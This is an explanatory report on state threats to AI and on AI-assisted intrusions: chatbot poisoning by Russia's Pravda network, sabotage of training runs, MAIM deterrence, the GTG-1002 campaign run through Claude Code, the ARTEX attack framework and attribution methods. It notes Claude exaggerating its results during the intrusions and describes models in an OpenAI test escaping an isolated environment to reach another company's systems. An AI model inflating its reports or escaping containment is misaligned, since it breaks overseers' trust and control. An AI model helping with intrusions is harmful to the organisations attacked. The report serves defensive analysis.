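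In 2025 a single hacker, known as Pliny the Liberator, reportedly placed text in public code repositories that made it easier to get around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. This makes it more plausible that a state could do something similar, but it is not evidence that one has. No backdoor planted by a state has been documented, but that is only modestly reassuring because whoever planted one would want it to stay dormant during tests.

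### Russia's Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence Western models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it thought they were meant for machines. It called the practice "LLM grooming".

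It is less clear who directs the network. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* identifies the network's founder as a web developer from Crimea who once worked briefly for a state IT company. That background fits a state operation but doesn't prove that a Russian agency directs it.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding some of the material in Common Crawl, where developers look for training data. Its presence there does not show how much of it any particular model learned, because the developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their data and others may have done the same.

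Most studies instead ask chatbots about false claims and count how often the chatbots repeat them. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a test of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of answers.

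Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning. Nearly all the citations came in reply to questions about obscure details that only the network's sites covered. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

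Two later studies tested AI models on other Russian material. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports tests of Claude and a Mistral model on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from an EU-sanctioned outlet founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin.

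| Study | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| GDI | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% for the two models |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from the sanctioned outlet | About one in six |

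The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot asked about a famous lie finds many articles that debunk it, but one asked about an invented scandal in a small town may find only the false story. None of these percentages measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers a month about Ukraine, but it got that figure by multiplying several rough guesses, so an error in any of them changes the total.

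These results also don't show that anyone has poisoned the models. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and may just be repeating what they find. The company running the chatbot can fix that by blocking a site from its search results, but if a model learned the claim in training, the company may have to retrain it.

### Interfering with a training run

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and interruptions are common. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers therefore save copies of the model often and restart from the last one. An attacker who cut the power once would usually destroy only the work done since the last copy. Small faults introduced over a long period might do more harm, because engineers could mistake them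 for ordinary breakdowns.

The clearest public case of sabotaged AI training involved an insider at a Chinese company, and nothing suggests that a state was involved. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said the interference had not affected its commercial models and that online claims of enormous losses were exaggerated.

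An intruder with enough access to steal a model's weights might be able to change them instead. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude changes a minor threat because the model would suddenly perform worse than its saved copies. They worry more about somebody secretly replacing the whole model with a poisoned one. A developer can guard against this by checking the model's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, before using it. Banerjee and Aarne did not study attacks that slow training by adding bugs to the training software, but thought these quite plausible during an intense AI race between the United States and China.

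### Drones over the Gulf

The attacks on Amazon's data centres came in the first days of the war with Iran. On 1 March 2026 the company's cloud division, AWS, reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut its power. AWS then told customers that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Reuters reported another disruption in Bahrain on 23 March, after more drone activity.

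AWS divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. The strikes badly affected two at once, disrupting banks, payment companies and others. AWS advised customers to copy their data and move their work to other parts of the world. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because of its supposed role in supporting the American military. It is less clear whether the drones that hit the data centres in the Emirates were aimed at them.

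This was a military attack rather than cyber sabotage, and there is no public evidence that any of the buildings was training a frontier model. But the attack shows that an enemy can put a large company's data centres out of action without hacking anything. Similar data centres in Virginia or Texas are well beyond the range of Iranian drones, so an attack there would need longer-range weapons, people on the ground or hackers.

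### Power and imported equipment

Hackers might find it easier to attack what a data centre depends on, such as the power grid, than the centre itself. Most large sites have batteries and generators, so a short power cut need not stop them. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at once. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. An attacker who could trigger such a switch repeatedly might cause trouble for everyone else on the grid.

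Cooling is another weak point, because data centres use controllers similar to those that hackers tampered with in French supermarkets. But AI chips usually slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot, so an attack on cooling would be more likely to cause an outage than to destroy the chips.

Damaged equipment could take a long time to replace. The United States imports most of its large power transformers, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so a war there could stop new supplies even if no American data centre were attacked.

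A foreign state could also gain access through imported equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and in some batteries. The report relied on two unnamed people and did not establish what the devices were for.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous AI race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

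Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that states have good reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that controlled it might dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, then openly attack data centres or power plants through computer networks, and finally bomb them. Since each side knows that the other can do this, neither should risk a bid for dominance. The three said the leading AI powers were already in this position.

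For the threat to work, a state has to see a rival's bid for superintelligence coming. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the theory assumes. Satellites can show a large data centre but not what it is computing, and they may not detect a better algorithm at all. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. They have a point, because AI companies employ thousands of people and by their own account cannot keep out the best state hackers. But stealing a company's messages is easier than using them to judge whether the company is months or years from superintelligence.

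The attack also has to stop the project for long enough to matter. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that it would. A developer can keep copies of a model in several countries and resume training elsewhere, just as AWS's customers moved their work out of the Gulf. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Under the theory, a state whose quiet sabotage fails can turn to more destructive attacks, which makes the threat more effective but also more dangerous to carry out.

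Controlling escalation may be the hardest part. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned in a 2025 commentary that MAIM could make the rivalry less stable. A country that could survive a nuclear attack and strike back had little reason to shoot first, but a country that fears a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance which projects count as dangerous and how each side would respond. These steps would help, but such an agreement requires rivals to trust each other's descriptions of their most secret work. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that the alternatives, including an open race for dominance, would be worse, which could be true even if MAIM is unreliable.

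There is no public evidence that fear of foreign sabotage has made a leading developer slow down. Anthropic attributed its delay in November 2026 mainly to work on security and alignment. The theory predicts restraint mainly when a state is close to a decisive lead, so it has not really been tested yet.

MAIM also faces Gartzke's "use and lose" problem, because a state that proves it has access to a rival's data centre may lose that access. Threatening a missile strike avoids this problem, which makes it the most believable version of the threat, but also the most likely to start a war.

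## How have state hackers used AI in their intrusions?

State hackers used to ask AI models for help with single tasks, but some now let the models run most of a break-in. This has made intrusions faster and allowed hackers to attack more organisations at once. However, they still rely mainly on old methods, and most of their known attempts failed. Officials also suspect Chinese hackers of using AI to break into American government agencies, though no official has confirmed it on the record.

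### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the first detailed case. In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The company could confirm only a "handful" of break-ins.

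The hackers wrote software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. A person chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The hackers reviewed its work before it attacked, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or copied data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes.

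Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but it did not publish the detailed calculation. The company can see only what the hackers did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out work they did elsewhere. The remaining 10 to 20% included the most important decisions.

Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check all of its results, which presumably used up some of the time they had saved. They mostly used standard open-source tools.

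Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same hackers. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks. He praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it had linked the hackers to China, and whom they had attacked. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution at the time, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Anthropic had mixed motives for publishing the case, which exposed a failure of its safeguards but also advertised Claude's abilities. The company's records are good evidence of how the hackers used Claude, but outsiders have much less reason to be confident about who the hackers were.

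For some months, such cases seemed rare. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described hackers' use of AI agents (models that plan and carry out a series of steps) as early experiments. Microsoft had not seen hackers use agents on a large scale, and thought this was because agents were unreliable and posed a risk to the hackers' own operations.

### ARTEX

In July 2026 someone using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one or more, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and gives them a target and a goal.

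The Japanese technology site @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* summarises Microsoft's analysis of how the program works:

1. A model divides the goal into smaller objectives that the program can check.
2. A "planner" agent reads a shared record of everything found so far and issues a short instruction.
3. A "worker" agent carries out the instruction with ordinary testing tools and adds the results to the record.
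4. The planner chooses the next step, and the cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or a set limit.
5. A "reporter" agent writes up each flaw with proof that it works.

The checks and proofs may catch some of the false results that troubled GTG-1002's operators.

Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but hackers using ARTEX can connect another model if they lose access to one. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that no single company can contain ARTEX with its own safeguards or see all of its activity in its own records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable, cheap and unlikely to refuse requests.

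Autumn-27 withdrew the code in October because of the abuse and denied any part in the attacks. By then others had copied it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants in November. Also in November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft has not linked ThreatBook to the attacks.

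### What companies and agencies have observed

On 21 October Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, for a break-in at the American IT company ConnectWise. The hackers obtained the login details of an application that ConnectWise's customers had already allowed into their Microsoft 365 accounts. Singh (2026) reports in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* that they tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft's figure counts attempts, though some accounts treat all of these customers as victims. Microsoft also cautioned that even a successful sign-in did not prove that the hackers had copied anything.

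The group also tried to guess passwords. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that this produced more than 151,000 failed logins in five days and no successful ones.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives the security company Huntress's count of ConnectWise customers that the hackers got into. It also describes a campaign by Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike considers a Chinese espionage group.

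| Campaign | Attacked | Known successes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful |
| Storm-0940, guessing passwords | 327 accounts at eight organisations | None |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customers | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine |

The true number of successes may be higher, because each company sees only some of the victims. But much of the ConnectWise campaign's reach came from one stolen set of login details that thousands of customers had reason to trust, and a hacker could have exploited those details without AI.

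On 25 November Microsoft named six groups that had added the AI framework ARTEX to their tools, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). It links Salt Typhoon, which broke into American telephone companies, Crystal Typhoon and Storm-0940 to China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet to North Korea. The sixth, Storm-3358, is after money, according to Infobae. In the fastest case Microsoft described, an AI agent went from searching public code for secret keys to copying data from a company's online key store in five minutes. But Microsoft found that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques".

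*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Google found ARTEX and two similar programs while helping victims of break-ins. In a notice on 13 November, the FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX to at least August and warned that the program let small groups run several campaigns at once. The FBI thought ARTEX was especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. According to Hindustan Times, CISA said in early December that it was seeing such programs with "growing regularity" and that they increased the speed and scale of intrusions.

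These accounts are not fully independent. The FBI's notice covers the ConnectWise attack. The FBI and Microsoft both report that some hackers gained privileged access in under three hours, and they may be describing the same intrusions.

### AI models on the victim's own network

A hacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves records with the company that runs it, which is how Anthropic was able to study GTG-1002. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google described in September 2026 how hackers linked to China had avoided this by installing AI models on cloud networks they had already broken into, which made their activity harder to detect. Because the models ran on the victims' networks, the victims presumably also paid for the computing.

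Google described another case in which attackers took over part of a cloud network, then planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in less than six hours. Google's description does not link the attackers to a state. They collected more than 23,800 secrets, including keys to AI services. Such keys let hackers run AI models at somebody else's expense, and Amazon found that the largest ARTEX campaign it observed that autumn used stolen keys to search for more.

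### Break-ins at American agencies

On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into several government agencies. Very little of this is on the record. The FBI has confirmed that hackers used ARTEX against government organisations, among others. But Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the bureau's notice did not connect ARTEX to the break-ins at American agencies or blame China for them. Microsoft's findings about Storm-0940 do not show that the group carried out those break-ins.

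The rest comes from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press that hackers had got into an unclassified CIA system for analysing publicly available information. The official said that no classified material was involved and that the agency had resolved the problem. Officials told the *New York Times* about suspected intrusions involving the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use. The CIA and CISA declined to comment. The White House and the FBI did not immediately answer questions, according to AsiaOne.

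It is also unclear what the hackers took. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that they stole data from the CIA and two other intelligence agencies, but according to Gulf News, investigators did not yet know whether they had obtained anything particularly sensitive.

The officials thought China-linked hackers were "most likely" responsible. Officials and experts found it unusual that so many break-ins had succeeded at about the same time. Dakota Cary, the China specialist, told the newspaper that China's security services are often among the first to use a better hacking tool. This makes the suspicion plausible, but anyone can download ARTEX, so finding it on a network is weak evidence of who broke in. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations "politically motivated disinformation".

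### Tests on simulated networks

AI models have done much better in government tests than in known attacks by hackers. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, after making almost no progress on it 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

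In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a test of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

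Vapor Panda is known to have broken into nine of its 200 or more targets, fewer than one in 20. This rate is not directly comparable with the rate in the simulated test. The simulated network was weakly defended, and such tests have a built-in route to the goal. A real network may have no such route, and its defenders can block an account or disconnect a computer during the attack. Detectable activity also matters much less when nobody is trying to catch the intruder. The testers had also switched off safeguards on the American models.

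Many ARTEX users choose cheap models, so the field cases may also understate what the best models could do. The tests are therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly, but they cannot show how many well-defended companies a state could break into.

### More attempts on the same weaknesses

Hackers can tolerate a low success rate if each attempt costs little. If a real attempt cost £65, as in the British test, and nine in 200 succeeded, each break-in would cost about £1,400 in model fees. This figure is rough because real targets vary and people still have to choose them and check the results. But it suggests why small organisations should worry. Skilled hackers might never have got round to attacking Alder Valley Water, the invented utility, but an automated search could find its outdated remote-access device along with thousands of others.

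Long before ARTEX, simple programs could try thousands of passwords a minute. The AI adds the ability to read the result and choose the next step without waiting for a person. This matters most at night and at weekends, when three hours may pass before anyone looks at an alarm.

The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. South Korean police arrested seven suspected members of a gang that had stolen about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. China's and Russia's services already have skilled hackers, so they probably gain less from such tools than criminals do, although AI can free their best people for harder targets. States with less skilled hackers could gain more than China or Russia.

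Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI exploits existing gaps, such as default passwords and missing updates, and does not yet give hackers access where basic security is sound. The state cases fit that conclusion, but an accident in July 2026 suggests it may not stay true for long. During a test at OpenAI, several of the company's models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. ARTEX may benefit from such abilities with little change, since its users can connect a better model.

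For now, ARTEX seems better suited to quick theft than to pre-positioning, because it does nothing by default to hide its activity, unlike intruders who live off the land. A patient intruder could still use it to get into a utility and then continue manually.

### What defenders gain

Defenders have a chance to notice ARTEX because it sends bursts of varied requests and retries them faster than a person could, which stands out in a network's logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that such programs "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security, but warned that future versions may be stealthier. The FBI worries that defenders who notice the attack may have too little time to stop it. Microsoft therefore recommends systems that interrupt an attack automatically.

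Defenders can also deceive attackers' AI agents. @IT reports that Microsoft recommends decoy computers and "fake wins", planted evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. According to Microsoft, decoys and similar measures reduced attack traffic and produced accurate alarms. Amazon set up decoys that imitated AI services, and the attackers' agents sent the decoys records of the attackers' campaigns.

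AI can also find weaknesses before an intruder does. Microsoft's Project Perception, which the company planned to open for public testing in August 2026, uses one group of agents to look for ways in, another to investigate suspicious events and a third to correct faulty settings. @IT's *Mythos超え”AIモデルを搭載 Microsoft新セキュリティ基盤の実力とは？* (2026) reports that an AI system Microsoft built for managing software flaws scored 96% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, 12 points more than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Microsoft sells the system and produced these figures itself, and a good test score does not show that the system can stop an intruder.

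Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody fixes it, and Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Officials quoted by Hindustan Times worry that rushed repairs could cause outages. Alder Valley might have to stop a pump to update its controller, and the utility would have the same number of engineers to make repairs even if an AI model found 50 flaws in a night.

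## How is an intrusion traced to a state?

Attribution is the judgment of who carried out an intrusion and which state was behind it. Investigators start with the traces on the victim's machines, compare them with earlier operations, and look for evidence of who employs the hackers. They can often identify the state with reasonable confidence, but the unit is harder to identify. Outsiders can seldom check the whole case because governments keep some of their evidence secret.

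### From a machine to a government

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution is a matter of degree rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In their account, the result depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the mistakes the hackers make. Their model has three levels. On the tactical level, specialists work out how the intrusion happened. On the operational level, analysts combine the technical findings with other information to understand what kind of attack it was and what the attackers needed for it. On the strategic level, officials decide who is responsible, why they did it and what to do about it.

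Suppose somebody stops the pumps at Alder Valley Water, the invented utility. The logs contain an internet address that leads to a rented server. If the same server controlled malware in a shipping company's network last year, the two victims may have the same attacker. This link doesn't identify the hacker, who may have made a mistake that could, such as logging in once from home or reusing an old nickname. Even then, investigators have to find out whether this person works for an intelligence service or a contractor, or acts alone.

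The Diamond Model, which three American analysts published in 2013 and Burton used to examine intent, also gives this search some order. An analyst who knows one of its four elements (attacker, victim, tools or infrastructure) uses it to find another. Malware from Alder Valley might contain a server's address, the server's records might reveal more victims, and the list of victims might suggest who would want to target them. The model also distinguishes the operator who carries out the intrusion from the customer who benefits.

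*L'acteur iranien présumé UNC1549 cible les secteurs de l'aérospatiale* (Jacob, 2024) describes a typical chain of this kind. The security company Mandiant was investigating spying on aerospace and defence companies in the Middle East. It found malware on a fake recruitment website whose text matched that of a site a group called UNC1549 had used in 2022. Somebody in Iran had also uploaded an early version of another program from the campaign to a public malware collection, and that version contacted a server in Iran. Mandiant linked the spying to UNC1549 with moderate confidence. UNC1549 overlaps with Tortoiseshell, a group that public reports connect with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Each step is reasonable, but the attribution to the Guard depends on all of them being right.

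### Spies, intercepts and leaks

Intelligence services can sometimes get evidence that examining the victim's computers would not produce. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014, and had also gained access to a security camera that showed who entered the room where the hackers worked.

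Ordinary detective work helps too. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four GRU officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. One of them had kept a taxi receipt for a trip from near a GRU building to a Moscow airport.

Leaked documents can link hackers to their employer, which malware rarely does. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) examines internal documents of the Iranian group Charming Kitten that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2025. The documents include monthly performance reports, records of hours worked and reviews signed by supervisors. DomainTools concluded that the hackers worked within a military chain of command. Somebody could forge such documents, but that would take far more work than adding a few foreign words to a program.

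### What a confidence level means

American intelligence agencies state their confidence as high, moderate or low. High confidence generally means they have good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful.

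These levels describe the evidence. The agencies express probability separately, in words such as "likely" or "almost certainly" (at least 95%). Agencies can also hold the same judgment with different levels of confidence. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had wanted to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. Security companies use similar words without a common definition, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high".

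### The evidence against Shahid Kaveh

France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre needed four weeks to blame Iran's Shahid Kaveh unit for the October 2026 attack on French refrigerators. Outlook India lists four clues from the centre's five-page report:

- The attackers' infrastructure had also scanned equipment made by Schneider Electric.
- The attackers used FOFA, a scanning tool that the centre associates with the unit.
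- CyberbanNews, the unit's own propaganda outlet, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- The infrastructure contained traces of Farsi.

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* adds that earlier reconnaissance had used Modbus, a common standard for communication between industrial devices. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, also mentioned internet addresses linked to devices in Iran, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026).

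The table gives a rough estimate of how easily somebody else could have produced each clue.

| Clue | Ease of faking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure shared with earlier scans | Hard | An impostor would need to use the same servers |
| Publicity on CyberbanNews | Hard for an outsider | But the unit could claim somebody else's attack |
| Internet addresses in Iran | Moderate | An impostor could hijack a device there |
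| Farsi traces | Easy | A few words are enough |
| Use of FOFA | Very easy | Other hackers use it too |
| Modbus scans | Very easy | Most searches for industrial equipment could include them |

The shared infrastructure is the best of these clues, but it connects the attack only with whoever ran the earlier scans, so the conclusion also depends on how France identified them. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Shahid Kaveh carried out massive reconnaissance of Schneider Electric systems, including some in France, in April 2026. The unit has also had scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024, so the attack was within its abilities.

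The use of FOFA adds little to the evidence against Iran. Révolution Énergétique's *Des petites centrales hydroélectriques françaises victimes de cyberattaques attribuées à l'Iran* describes it as a search engine for devices exposed to the internet, and any hacker looking for refrigeration controllers might use such a tool, even without meaning to frame Iran.

The early publicity is harder to judge. By 13 October the empty refrigerators were already in the news, so CyberbanNews did not need inside knowledge to write about them. Outlook India notes that the unit's earlier propaganda exaggerated some attacks and claimed others that never took place. Montana Public Radio reports that Cyber Isnaad Front, one of the names that France ties to Shahid Kaveh, released a video about its attack on an Israeli food plant shortly before the French attack, and that the video contained a taunt in French.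 This is more suggestive, but the taunt referred to protests about education, so it could be a coincidence.

One careful impostor could have planted both the Farsi and the Iranian addresses, so together they are weaker evidence than they look. However, that impostor would also have needed the servers from the earlier scans. The public case against Iran is therefore fairly persuasive but not conclusive. The intelligence services that belong to the centre may have better evidence that they cannot publish.

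None of the technical clues could show who commands the unit. France nevertheless named Hamid Reza Lashgarian, the head of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command, and Mahdi Lashgarian and Reza Salarvand as the unit's commanders. The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026) found little independent corroboration of Mahdi Lashgarian's background or duties. Salarvand's name had appeared in leaked documents attributed to the unit in 2021. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Beccuau also found links to Shahid Shoostari, although the foreign ministry blames only Shahid Kaveh for carrying out the attack.

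Iran's foreign ministry "categorically rejects" the accusation, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). In The Tribune's *Iran blames Israeli "disinformation machine" for French fridge-hack and US assassination plot*, the ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, blames an Israeli campaign and argues that Iran has no reason to disrupt ordinary people's lives. His point about motive deserves some weight, because France had largely stayed out of the war. But Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The Irish Times that Iran had clearly threatened to disrupt the global economy. The denial is weak evidence, since Iran would probably have denied the attack whether or not it was responsible.

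### Two Russian suspects in Poland

Investigators disagreed about which hackers carried out the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites. CERT Polska focused on the servers and routers the attackers had used, which matched the infrastructure of the FSB-linked group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear.

The security company ESET blamed the GRU's Sandworm group with medium confidence because the wiper closely resembled others the group had used. Dragos reached a similar conclusion with moderate confidence. CERT Polska also noticed the resemblance but thought it too general to show who wrote the wiper. In the terms of the Diamond Model, ESET worked from the attackers' tools and CERT Polska from their infrastructure.

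Both findings could be partly right. One group may have broken in and handed its access to the other, as ESET had seen a different group do for Sandworm in Ukraine. Someone may also have imitated Sandworm's wipers, which researchers have described publicly for years. A similar doubt arose in 2021, when France's cyber agency ANSSI found many similarities between Sandworm's earlier campaigns and break-ins through software from the French company Centreon. An independent expert in Estado de Minas' *Agência francesa de segurança cibernética revela supostos ataques de hackers russos* (2021) warned that similar methods did not guarantee that Sandworm was responsible.

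The dispute does little to weaken the case against Russia, because the FSB and the GRU both serve the Russian state. It matters more to a government choosing whom to punish, or to a utility that has prepared for espionage from one group and sabotage from the other. The formal attribution in July 2026 named the FSB.

In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), American agencies were similarly careful about naming the unit responsible. They blamed that year's attacks on hackers affiliated with Iran and mentioned CyberAv3ngers (Shahid Kaveh) only as the source of similar past activity.

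### Multiplying the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how clues combine. Suppose only two groups, A and B, could have carried out an attack, and each seems equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Investigators then find a type of server that A uses in 40% of its attacks and B in 10%, which favours A by 4 to 1. They also find malware that favours A by 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92% (12/13), that A carried out the attack.

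Now suppose B could easily have copied A's malware and had good reason to. The resemblance may then be just as likely whichever group was responsible, so the clue no longer helps. The odds fall to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Multiplying is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that if A was responsible, finding the server makes the malware no more or less likely, and the same holds for B. The clues are not independent if both groups buy servers and malware together from one contractor, or if investigators count a single trace several times. Five Farsi words that each seemed to favour Iran by 3 to 1 would give odds of 243 to 1, or a probability of more than 99%. If one person typed all five into one file, they are closer to a single clue, which would give 75%.

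The same method shows why investigators can be more confident about the state than about the unit. Suppose A and B both work for Russia, and there is a 5% chance that somebody else was responsible. The probability that Russia did it is 95%. The probability that A did it is 95% of 92%, or about 88%. If B could have copied the malware, the probability for A falls to 76%, but the probability for Russia is still 95%.

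Investigators rarely have enough past cases to measure these ratios, so the final percentage means little. The calculation is more useful for finding which clue the conclusion depends on.

### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware later named Olympic Destroyer shut down the organisers' computers. The official website failed, Wi-Fi stopped working and some visitors could not print their tickets. Staff restored the main systems overnight.

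Researchers soon found code in Olympic Destroyer that resembled malware from North Korea and China. The most convincing resemblance was in the "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program and that indicates which versions of the tools built it. The header matched one from a wiper belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean group, and few people would think to fake such an obscure record.

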